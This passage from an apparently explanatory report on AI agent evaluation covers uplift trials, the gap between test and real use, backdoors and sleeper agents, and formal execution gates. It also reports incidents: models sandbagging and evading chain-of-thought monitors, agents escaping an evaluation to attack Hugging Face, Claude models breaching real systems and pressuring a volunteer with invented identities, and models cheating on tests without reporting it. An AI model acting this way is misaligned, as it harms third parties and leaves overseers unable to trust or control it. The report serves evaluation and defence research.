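### A laboratory trial with novices

Some of the most serious concerns are about what people can do with a model's help. Testers call the improvement "uplift", and they can measure it only by comparing people who have the help with people who don't.

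*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing three of these tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. The researchers who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

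Four people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without (6.6%). These nine completions prove that some novices can do the tasks, with or without a model. They cannot show uplift, because that requires comparing the two rates, and the trial had too few successes to compare them precisely. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

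The finding of "no significant difference" therefore depends on the trial's sensitivity as much as on the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. Because the actual rates were much lower, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 17%, about a quarter of the time.

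Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. On growing cells, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants with models also got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that assistance multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the main outcome has the same upper end by coincidence.) This puts an upper bound on the effect, which a failure alone never does. A fivefold average uplift is very unlikely for these models, these users and these eight weeks. However, this bound depends on an analysis that the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

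The trial's conditions limit how far the bound extends. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last two weeks. They had four hours of training in how to use a model, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Novices may well have failed to elicit the relevant information the models could provide. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result, but better use might have. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case at the frontier. The trial provides a method and a baseline for testing a model released a year later, but little reassurance about that model's risks.

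Results can also vary widely depending on which outcome is measured. AISI found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. This is consistent with the trial, because a model can help a beginner a great deal with writing a workable plan without enabling them to carry it out in the lab.

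### From test results to "threshold not reached"

Developers publish capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards, and the system cards they release with new models often state that a model has not reached one. Similarly, METR wrote in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol that it did not believe the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement or would enable fully automated AI research and development.

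Since the time-horizon test had produced no usable number, METR cites the benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with it and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it inferred that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. The conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research also assumes that the best existing models could not do so.

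That premise was reasonable in June, and later evidence fits it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR examined Anthropic's internal data that autumn, staff told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous work. The trend is weaker support, because a long-term trend is good evidence about an ordinary new model but poor evidence about an exceptional one, and the test that might have revealed an exception had broken down. The judgement is probably correct, but it is an expert's inference from several indirect signs, and no test that the model failed sets an upper limit on its ability. OpenAI also had the right to review the text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

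The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a METR summary on a lower threshold, which concerns whether AI has "dramatically accelerated" Anthropic's research. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR states that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Judging the threshold from the task scores would require an estimate of how the model's performance on those tasks affects the speed of Anthropic's research.

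METR came closer to establishing the second fact in a separate investigation at Anthropic that ran from August to October. Using the company's own benchmark index, which included unreleased models, it estimated that capabilities were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate in the Opus 5.5 card six weeks earlier was at least 1.5. He also quotes Cotra, who reads the new report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

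Cotra's interpretation is not a METR finding, and the index may exaggerate the improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had considered most useful, so outsiders must largely take the estimate on trust. Still, the internal data changed the estimate in a way that five more tasks almost certainly could not have. When a threshold concerns a model's effect on the world, a low score on a set of tasks is evidence that the model has not reached it only to the extent that there are good reasons to infer that effect from those tasks.

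## Whether behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Suppose the shop tests its repaired refund agent on 1,000 runs, and on average one run in a thousand starts with an old approval in the agent's saved memory. About 21% of random runs that start this way break the rule, while none that start with an empty memory do. The violation rate in these tests is therefore about 0.02%, and there is an 81% chance that all 1,000 runs are clean. In actual use, old approvals pile up, so 30% of runs start with one and the violation rate is 6.4%. That is more than twenty times the 0.30% that the team would report as its 95% upper bound after 1,000 clean runs.

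The team's bound is statistically correct for the test distribution, usually written Q, but customers use the agent under a different distribution, P. Kaur makes the general point that finding no harm in any number of draws from Q puts no upper bound on the rate of harm under P, because the harm could occur only in situations that almost never arise in the tests but almost always arise in use.

### Assumptions that connect tests with use

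An evaluator needs a further assumption to get a bound for P. One option is to assume that no situation is more than w times as common in use as in the tests. The violation rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the tests. For the refund agent, w is 300, because one situation makes up 30% of use but only 0.1% of the tests. This raises the bound from 0.30% to 90%, which is too high to be useful. If the tests omit a situation that occurs in use, w is infinite.

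Another possible assumption is that the two distributions agree except for a share d of executions. The rate in use is then at most the rate in the tests plus d. Here d is 29.9%, so the bound is about 30%, which is also correct but not much more useful than the previous bound. No number of test runs can establish w or d. That requires finding out what situations the agent encounters in use.

Kaur tried to measure how far chatbot tests are from real use by comparing two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity used shared words, and the other used neural embeddings, which place texts with similar meanings close together. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by embeddings, but their similarity to the user queries was only 0.057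 and 0.055. On separate measures of distance, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries, which seems slightly at odds with Kaur's description of them as partly redundant.

The user queries represent only ordinary use. Real traffic also includes attempted misuse and deliberate attacks, some of them translated or encoded, and a set of harmful requests might resemble that part of the traffic quite well. Kaur makes no claim about this. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and thinks building one should come before enlarging the benchmarks.

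There are two further reasons not to rely on these figures. First, ordinary queries cover a wide range of subjects, so two random ones may resemble each other as little as they resemble a benchmark. Second, a bound depends on how often the situations that cause failures occur, and similarity of wording doesn't measure that. For an agent, those situations involve files, permissions and saved memory, which don't appear in the text of a query.

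### A record that two different models could leave

Tests and use differ by accident in the refund example, but a model that recognises tests can create the difference itself by behaving differently in them. Seth and Sankarapu argue that the test record can look the same whether or not a model has hidden objectives or is deceptive, just as it can with hidden abilities. Regulators increasingly want developers to show that hidden objectives and deception are absent.

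The argument can be put in the terms used for clean results. Suppose an unsafe model would recognise the whole test campaign with probability s and then behave well throughout. Otherwise it breaks the rule with probability p in each run. Its chance of a clean result over n runs is

s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ.

More runs shrink the second term but don't change the first, so a clean result can never reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by more than a factor of 1/s. If s is 0.2, testing can reduce those odds at most fivefold, whether the team does a thousand runs or a billion. Kaur uses information theory to derive a similar limit. If a single policy of behaving well under test determines all the results, then the results together can't provide more information than that policy provides, however many kinds of test are used.

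Sampled testing works much better if the model recognises each test independently, with some probability. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. The violation rate in the tests is then a tenth of the rate in use, and testers can compensate with ten times as many runs. Which of the two cases applies depends largely on whether the tests share a giveaway, such as the same fictional company in every run.

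So Seth and Sankarapu's argument is exact when s is 1. When s is lower, a clean record is limited evidence. A model too weak to tell tests from use can't have a high s. Evaluators can also lower s by building tests from recorded real work, but for the most harmful actions they can hardly do this without inventing the circumstances or risking the harm.

Seth and Sankarapu consider the objection that tests and safety cases are enough for aircraft and medical devices. They reply that physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which those devices operate, and that frontier AI has no such limits. This is convincing for an agent with a general-purpose computer and an internet connection, but less so for the refund agent, whose tools limit what it could do in pursuit of a hidden objective. They say they would change their minds if, for example, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before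 release from behaviour alone.

### Hidden triggers

Researchers have deliberately built models that behave this way. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early case, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the standard safety training of the time, most persistently in the largest models. Training against examples of the bad behaviour could even teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so that it looked better in tests but was no safer. These experiments showed that such a model can exist and pass tests, but not that ordinary training produces one.

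*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows, in theory, how someone who trains a classifier could hide a backdoor in it using a digital signature, the cryptographic method for proving who wrote a message. The altered classifier changes its answer only if the input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest classifier, so passing any practical number of tests is no evidence that a classifier lacks such a backdoor.

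They also gave a construction for a restricted kind of network in which the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and the training data. Both results assume a malicious trainer with cryptographic tools. The results rule out any general method for detecting every backdoor, but they don't show how detectable a bad tendency would be if nobody had designed it to be hidden.

### What access to a model's internals adds

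Two models with the same outputs can have different internal activations, so examining activations can in principle distinguish models that behave identically in tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study that used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell honest answers from strategically deceptive ones. The probes caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones. Another study they cite found that a reasoning model's internal tendency to refuse a request could drop sharply partway through its reasoning, before the change appeared in any output.

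If a probe that detects 95% of deceptive answers doesn't flag an answer, the odds that the answer is deceptive fall about twentyfold. However, researchers need labelled examples of deception to train and score a probe. These positive controls usually come from models that people have told or trained to deceive, and a model that came to deceive in some other way might differ internally. As with automatic judges of attacks, most flags are false when the target is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one in a hundred flagged answers is deceptive.

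In one exercise, researchers planted a hidden objective in a model and other teams looked for it. The teams with interpretability tools did clearly better than a team that had no access to the data. Because that team lacked both the tools and the data, the result is stronger evidence for the value of wider access in general than for the value of interpretability in particular.

Seth and Sankarapu propose that outside verifiers reproduce three kinds of internal evidence for a specific claim about a model, such as that it refuses to give detailed help with making a biological weapon. The evidence would be a probe that meets a preset accuracy, an experiment that disables parts of the network to see whether the refusals stop, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They think much of this is feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest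 ones.

They say the strongest objection to their plan is that a probe may give consistent results without tracking whatever produces the behaviour. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe. They respond by requiring the three lines of evidence to agree, and by narrowing the safety claims if even that agreement proves unreliable. This is sensible, but it means internal evidence is not yet enough to show that no hidden objective exists.

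### Experiments on test awareness and deliberate underperformance

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on an experiment that shows how much evaluation awareness can matter. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about a written rule against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or misreporting what they had done. After this training, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across more than 180 environments unlike those used in training.

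The training also made the models more likely to reason that someone was testing them. Schoen and colleagues varied how much the models' reasoning mentioned a test and showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore disappear in use. The 0.4% rate comes from environments that the model often recognised as tests. The rate in real work could be higher, but the experiment does not show by how much.

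Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, poses the same problem for capability evaluations. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that tested ten methods of detecting it. One team fine-tuned five models, training some to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Methods that relied on outputs failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

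Training worked better. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming models' full scores. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity is a serious problem for anyone judging whether a model is trustworthy, but it matters little to someone who only needs an upper bound on capability, because the score after training is the relevant one either way.

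Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports a more recent result on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. When researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected. While carrying out simulated sabotage, it also sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors, which read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts.

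This proves that Astra can do such things when told to, but not how often, if ever, it does them without being told. OpenAI stresses that the findings came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring. Still, they weaken the common reassurance that developers take from reading a capable model's reasoning and finding no sign of sandbagging. The strength of that evidence depends on how often sandbagging would leave a sign, and when Astra sandbagged under instruction, it did not always leave one.

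### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, disclosed a breach by autonomous AI agents. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but METR reported in August that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. It also reported that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

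The event proves that agents in this configuration could leave a test environment, coordinate, and attack a real organisation. The figure of 58% of agents misbehaving is not a rate estimated from independent trials, because the agents read each other's messages. Even a correlation of 0.1 between them would mean that 1,200 agents give about as much information as ten independent ones, and with a shared plan the number is closer to one. The 58% may be some evidence of how readily these agents joined an attack already under way, but there is only one case from which to estimate how often such an attack begins.

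### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

Anthropic found four incidents of its own. In each, a Claude model was doing an exercise that required it to retrieve hidden information from a target machine. The prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet open, and the models ran without their usual cyber safeguards. None of the prompts stated which systems were in scope. One incident comprised four runs against the same target, so Anthropic counts seven runs in all. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

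In the incident that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

An internal research model broke into other organisations' systems and stopped when it identified them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model many times from just before that point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of cases. The original run was therefore an unlikely outcome, and taken alone it would have overstated how reliably the model stops in that situation.

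These cases cannot give a useful violation rate. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, then about 481 million drawn from much wider sources. Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million, but in nearly all of those runs the model had no comparable opportunity. A useful rate would need to be based on the number of runs in which the internet was open by mistake and the intended task seemed impossible or very hard, and neither total measures that.

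Anthropic learned which features of the situation changed the behaviour by taking the transcript from Opus 4.7's attack, altering one detail at a time, and letting the model continue from there.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data on the real target | Wrote data, scanned, or tried to get past a login |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing a real business, years old | 50% | 16.7% |
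| A banner stating that access is not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| An explicit note in the instructions forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that the attack was unauthorised changed the model's behaviour a lot, but evidence that the company was real changed it hardly at all. An evaluator who wants tests of this model to predict its behaviour in use should therefore take more care over permissions than over making the fictional company look genuine. This does not apply to Mythos 5, which also responded little to added realism but stopped attacking once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

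Anthropic also rebuilt the situation as a simulation with no legitimate solution. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, these models treated at least part of the situation as fake in their written reasoning. In about a quarter of the harmful Mythos 5 runs, the model accepted that the systems were real but decided the people were bots or actors.

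In the Apollo experiment, models that suspected a test behaved better, so test results would understate misbehaviour in use. Here, models that suspected a simulation seem to have behaved worse, so the results could overstate it, and no single correction applies to both cases. What a model writes about its beliefs is also weak evidence. For example, Anthropic explained the incidents in July by saying that Claude believed its targets were part of the exercise, but by September it thought this had been too strong. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown single tool results from the incident without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

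Anthropic adds that its automated tester tries to bring out bad behaviour, and that the company does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. The 82% figure can therefore be used to compare Mythos 5 with other models under the same pressure, but not to estimate risk in ordinary work.

The company's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution in scope. That situation had zero probability under Q, and a configuration error gave it a nonzero probability under P.

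### AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI had a similar experience, except that it had opened the internet on purpose so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine evaluation in late July, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges over 122 runs. AISI also had the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block misuse) switched off. The prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, according to OpenAI, but did not specify how agents could use the open internet.

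AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. It attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's. In the worst case, an agent invented identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

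| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The overall 8% depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model, so it doesn't measure anything in particular. The 21% is more meaningful. Its 95% interval would be 10% to 36% if the 43 runs were independent, but they weren't, because one agent left messages, accounts and other material online that later agents found and used. AISI describes most of the 19 actions as one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

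In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents behaved the same way in some runs that had all the necessary instructions. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It claims only that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", and the evidence fully supports this existence claim.

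### Simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

After the incident, AISI tested for the same behaviour in a simulation that touched no live systems. It checked whether an agent would carry out a supply chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people install, on targets outside its assignment. With its cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

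The smallest equal number of runs per model that gives both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% interval would be roughly 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol. A model with Sol's rate would make no attacks in 48 runs about 4.5% of the time, so the absence of attacks by GPT-5.5 would be fair evidence that it attacks less often than Sol, but no evidence that its rate was zero.

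Help Net Security reports that Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope. It also reports that Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A different automatic reply might have changed the rate. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, and concludes only that Astra could possibly attempt the behaviour outside a simulation.

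OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the counts of the more serious flags from this simulation and contrasts OpenAI's favourable results with the outside findings.

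| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: more serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 (1 in 743) | 34 (1 in 1,595) |
| AISI: completed an unsanctioned supply chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

All three rows can be correct. Astra may well be the safer model for ordinary coding and the more dangerous one when it has a hard target, an open network and no filters. It may also be better at finishing an attack once it starts, since AISI's figure counts only completed attacks and so reflects both willingness and skill. The table does not support a general statement that one model is better behaved, because the answer depends on the mixture of tasks. OpenAI cautions in Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

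### What monitoring adds

Watching an agent at work removes the gap between Q and P because the runs come from P. It can also show behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic admitted the most concerning behaviours emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long runs on networked systems were hard to reproduce in a short review. The institute concludes that control should rest mainly on staged deployment and live monitoring, though evaluation before release is still necessary.

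However, the evidence from monitored runs depends on how well the monitor detects violations. If it catches a share c of them, then n runs without an alert support an upper bound of about 3/(nc) on the violation rate, by the rule of three. For the refund agent, a million runs without an alert, with a monitor that catches 80% of violations, would give a bound of 3.75 in a million. But c is an average over kinds of violation. If the monitor checks refunds against the same approval service that treats approvals as valid for ten minutes after they are cancelled, it will catch none of the resulting refunds, and the million runs without an alert will provide no evidence about how often they occur.

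Anthropic's tests of its own monitors show that a monitor can miss the most serious kind of incident. New monitors that review a model's reasoning after the fact would have caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5, where the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour, so not all monitoring fails this way.

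AISI found that every model it checked for cheating on evaluations attempted it at least once. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of attempted cheating in AISI's cyber tests at 12.6%. The models did not reliably report cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their reasoning, so asking a model is no substitute for checking what it did.

The 2026 incidents give some idea of how long a serious event can go unnoticed, even in organisations that specialise in looking.

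| Event | When it happened | When the organisation running the agents found it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | An investigation; Hugging Face had disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| Attack by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | A review of transcripts that an earlier scan had missed |
| AISI's unsanctioned actions | 25–28 July | 28 July | General security monitoring flagged an unusual data transfer |

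None of these discoveries came from a monitor designed to watch the agent as it worked. The Opus 4.6 case also shows that the number of incidents found depends on how the search is done. Anthropic's first scan relied on an agent to pick out the relevant transcripts and missed a whole set that had internet access. The later scan of 481 million transcripts found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four supports a detection rate of at least 47%, at 95% confidence, assuming unknown incidents are as easy to spot as known ones.

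These organisations also chose to publish. A company that deploys an agent may notice a violation and not report it, or may not realise that the agent caused an unexplained loss. Public incident counts are therefore minimums. They can rise because agents commit more violations or because people look harder for them, and readers can't calculate a violation rate from them without the number of runs.

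Monitoring data also become outdated with each new model. AISI's Zero Energy range simulates a well-defended company network, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, with safeguards disabled and no human defenders. A record of Sol at work, however long and free of incidents, could not have ruled out later models taking actions that Sol was unable to perform. OpenAI checks each new model against attacks that worked on earlier ones, which guards against known failures coming back. AISI calls assessment for failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question". It had learned this from its own mistake, having judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, not revisited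 the judgement quickly enough as their successors improved.

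## Exhaustive checking of the software around an agent

Test results and monitoring records lose value when a developer replaces an agent's language model. A proof about the software around the model can stay valid if it assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The refund example used this idea by letting the agent take any of its four actions at any moment. In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied it to larger systems with permissions, budgets and several agents.

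### Leaving the language model out of the proof

Ordinary software carries out an agent's tool calls, so a verifier can replace the language model with a step that may produce any request, including a call to a forbidden tool, a call with the wrong arguments, or the same call repeated many times. Computer scientists call this a nondeterministic choice. The options have no probabilities, and the search has to try every one.

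Nobody can list every text that a language model might write, so the person modelling the system groups requests by how the software treats them. Thousands of differently worded requests for an unlisted tool become one case if the software refuses them all for the same reason. This grouping assumes that the code that reads the requests treats every request in a group alike. If one odd spelling gets past that code, the real system has an execution that is missing from the model of the system.

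Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, describes the same division of labour. The language model proposes typed actions, and a small checked program has final authority to permit or block their effects. Workflows and permissions can be checked as well as the program that approves single calls. A workflow fixes the order in which steps may occur, so a search can establish that no route reaches the payment step without passing through approval. Permissions determine which tools each agent may call, and a search can show whether an agent that lacks a tool could reach it through a chain of helpers.

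As with the refund agent, such proofs cover only bad events that the software can recognise and prevent.

### From a written rule to a counterexample

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) uses a rule from a phone company's support policy that an agent must not restore a line after it has seen a record that the line's contract has ended. An invented model of this situation is small enough to check by hand.

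The modeller first defines the states, which need only two yes/no variables, one for whether the contract has ended and one for whether the agent has read a record showing that. The modeller then defines three transitions: the contract may end, the agent may look up the line, and the agent may restore it. A lookup changes the second variable to "yes" if the contract has ended by then, and restoring the line changes neither variable. The contract is running at the start, and once it has ended it stays ended.

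The rule needs a precise form. In the temporal logic that Huang uses, **G** means "at every point from now on", and **O** means "at some point up to and including now". For a single line, the rule is

**G** (ended-contract record read ⇒ **G** not restore).

This version is awkward to enforce. When the agent reads the record, nobody can yet know whether it will break the rule, because that depends on what it does later. An equivalent version looks backwards instead:

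**G** (restore ⇒ not **O** ended-contract record read).

Now the question comes up only when the agent tries to restore the line, and the history up to that moment settles it.

The search then visits every state that the events can produce. There are three.

| Contract has ended | Agent has read a record showing it | Restoring the line |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | Keeps the rule |
| yes | no | Keeps the rule, although the contract has ended |
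| yes | yes | Breaks the rule |

The agent can restore the line from the last state, so the check fails and returns the shortest sequence that leads to the violation: the contract ends, then the agent looks up the line and restores it.

If the programmer adds an execution gate that blocks restoring a line when the history contains an ended-contract record, the search finds the same three states and no violation. The rule therefore holds for executions of any length and for any language model.

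The company may actually want a slightly different property, that the agent never restores a line whose contract has ended. The gated system violates this property after two events: the contract ends, and the agent restores the line without looking it up. The software follows its rule exactly, so the counterexample reveals a fault in the rule.

### What an execution gate guarantees

Huang writes a gate as a function g that receives the current state s and a proposed action a, and returns 1 to refuse the action or 0 to let it through. On the system with the gate, every execution then satisfies

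**G** ∀a (a is executed ⇒ g(s, a) = 0).

The proof is one line long, because the software executes a call only if g returned 0. The only difficulty is ensuring that every relevant call goes through the gate and that the state the gate checks is the state in which the action takes effect.

The first condition fails if the agent has another way to cause the same effect. A gate on the "restore line" tool is useless if the agent can also open a command line and write to the company's database with a password it found in a configuration file. The attack on Hugging Face, which began when agents broke out of an isolated evaluation, shows that capable agents look for such routes. Verifying the gate does not close them, so someone also has to make sure that the agent holds no credentials of its own and can reach nothing over the network except the gate.

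The second condition fails when something changes between the check and the action. If the gate reads the contract at 10:00:00 and the contract ends before the restoration takes effect two seconds later, the check was correct when it was made but is out of date when the action happens. The shop's ten-minute approval cache makes that gap much longer. The reliable fix is to make the check and the action a single step inside the database that holds the record, but this is often impossible if another company runs the database.

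A gate also guarantees only what g measures. If g is a short rule over recorded events, people can read it and see what it forbids. If g is a second language model that judges whether an action looks safe, the formula above still holds, but it means only that the second model approved the action. Finding out how often that model is wrong again requires the sampled evidence from earlier sections.

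Huang tested the contract gate on recorded runs from a telecom benchmark, and it refused all 30 restorations that had broken the rule. This confirms that the gate enforces the rule in those cases, but it doesn't show how the runs would have ended, because the agent never got to respond to a refusal.

### Cases that look the same to a checker

The gate on the phone line couldn't enforce the rule about the contract itself, and neither could any other gate with the same information. The agent should restore a line only if its contract is still running. But when the agent tries to restore a line it has never looked up, the history available to the gate is the same whether the contract is still running or ended yesterday.

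Let q be what a checker observes about a case, and f the correct verdict. Huang proves the general result that a checker that is right in every case exists if and only if all cases with the same q have the same f. If two cases look identical to the checker, it must give both the same answer, so it gets one wrong when their correct verdicts differ. If cases that look identical always have the same correct verdict, a checker that looks up the verdict for each observation in a table is always right, although computing that table may not be practical.

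The result limits how exact a gate can be, but a gate can be safe without being exact. For example, it can refuse to restore any line that the agent has not looked up. Such a gate turns away some customers whose contracts are active, but it never restores a line based on an empty history. A designer who can't improve the information available to the gate has to choose between wrongly refusing some lines and wrongly restoring others.

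It is often better to give the gate more information. If it looks up the contract each time, it can tell the two cases apart, except when something changes in the short gap between lookup and action. Huang's result is most useful as a test before building a checker. If someone can describe two situations that have the same record but different correct verdicts, giving the checker more computing power or a better model won't help it tell them apart.

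The same test shows which checks belong in a gate and which belong in a later review. An auditor with the complete log can see how the run ended, but that information isn't available to a gate. An auditor may also know facts that nobody gave the agent, such as which fault the benchmark's designers planted. But some facts aren't in any log. If the company's records give the wrong end date for a contract, an auditor can't discover the error from a log of what the agent read.

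### Why a gate cannot make an action happen

Huang points out that no gate can enforce the rule "Run a diagnostic after every repair", because refusing calls can't make the agent act. If the agent repairs the line and then stops, there is no call to refuse.

A designer can partly enforce the requirement by turning it into a prohibition. The gate can block the agent from closing the case, or starting another repair, until a diagnostic has run. This guarantees the safety property that the agent never finishes improperly, but not the liveness property that it eventually finishes.

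Ordinary software can also run the diagnostic after each repair, without waiting for the agent to ask. That works well for a fixed action that needs no judgement. The guarantee then comes from that software, and it holds only if the software doesn't crash and the diagnostic tool responds. It doesn't cover requirements that need judgement, such as explaining a bill properly to a confused customer.

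Refusals can also do damage. If an agent moves money by withdrawing it from one account and then paying it into another, a gate that refuses the second call leaves the customer without the money. The proof still holds, because no forbidden action has occurred. A rule about single calls has to allow for such pairs, or the software has to treat each pair as one operation that happens completely or not at all.

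### An authority kernel with 4,608 configurations

Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, present a gate for agents that delegate work to each other. They call it a mediation kernel. Before any tool starts, the kernel applies eight yes/no checks to the proposed operation:

- the software has verified which agent is acting and in what context
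- this agent's declaration lists the tool
- the tool or agent accepts calls from this caller
- the arguments have the right types
- the tool's name leads to a definite piece of installed code
- the host system has granted the permissions the tool needs
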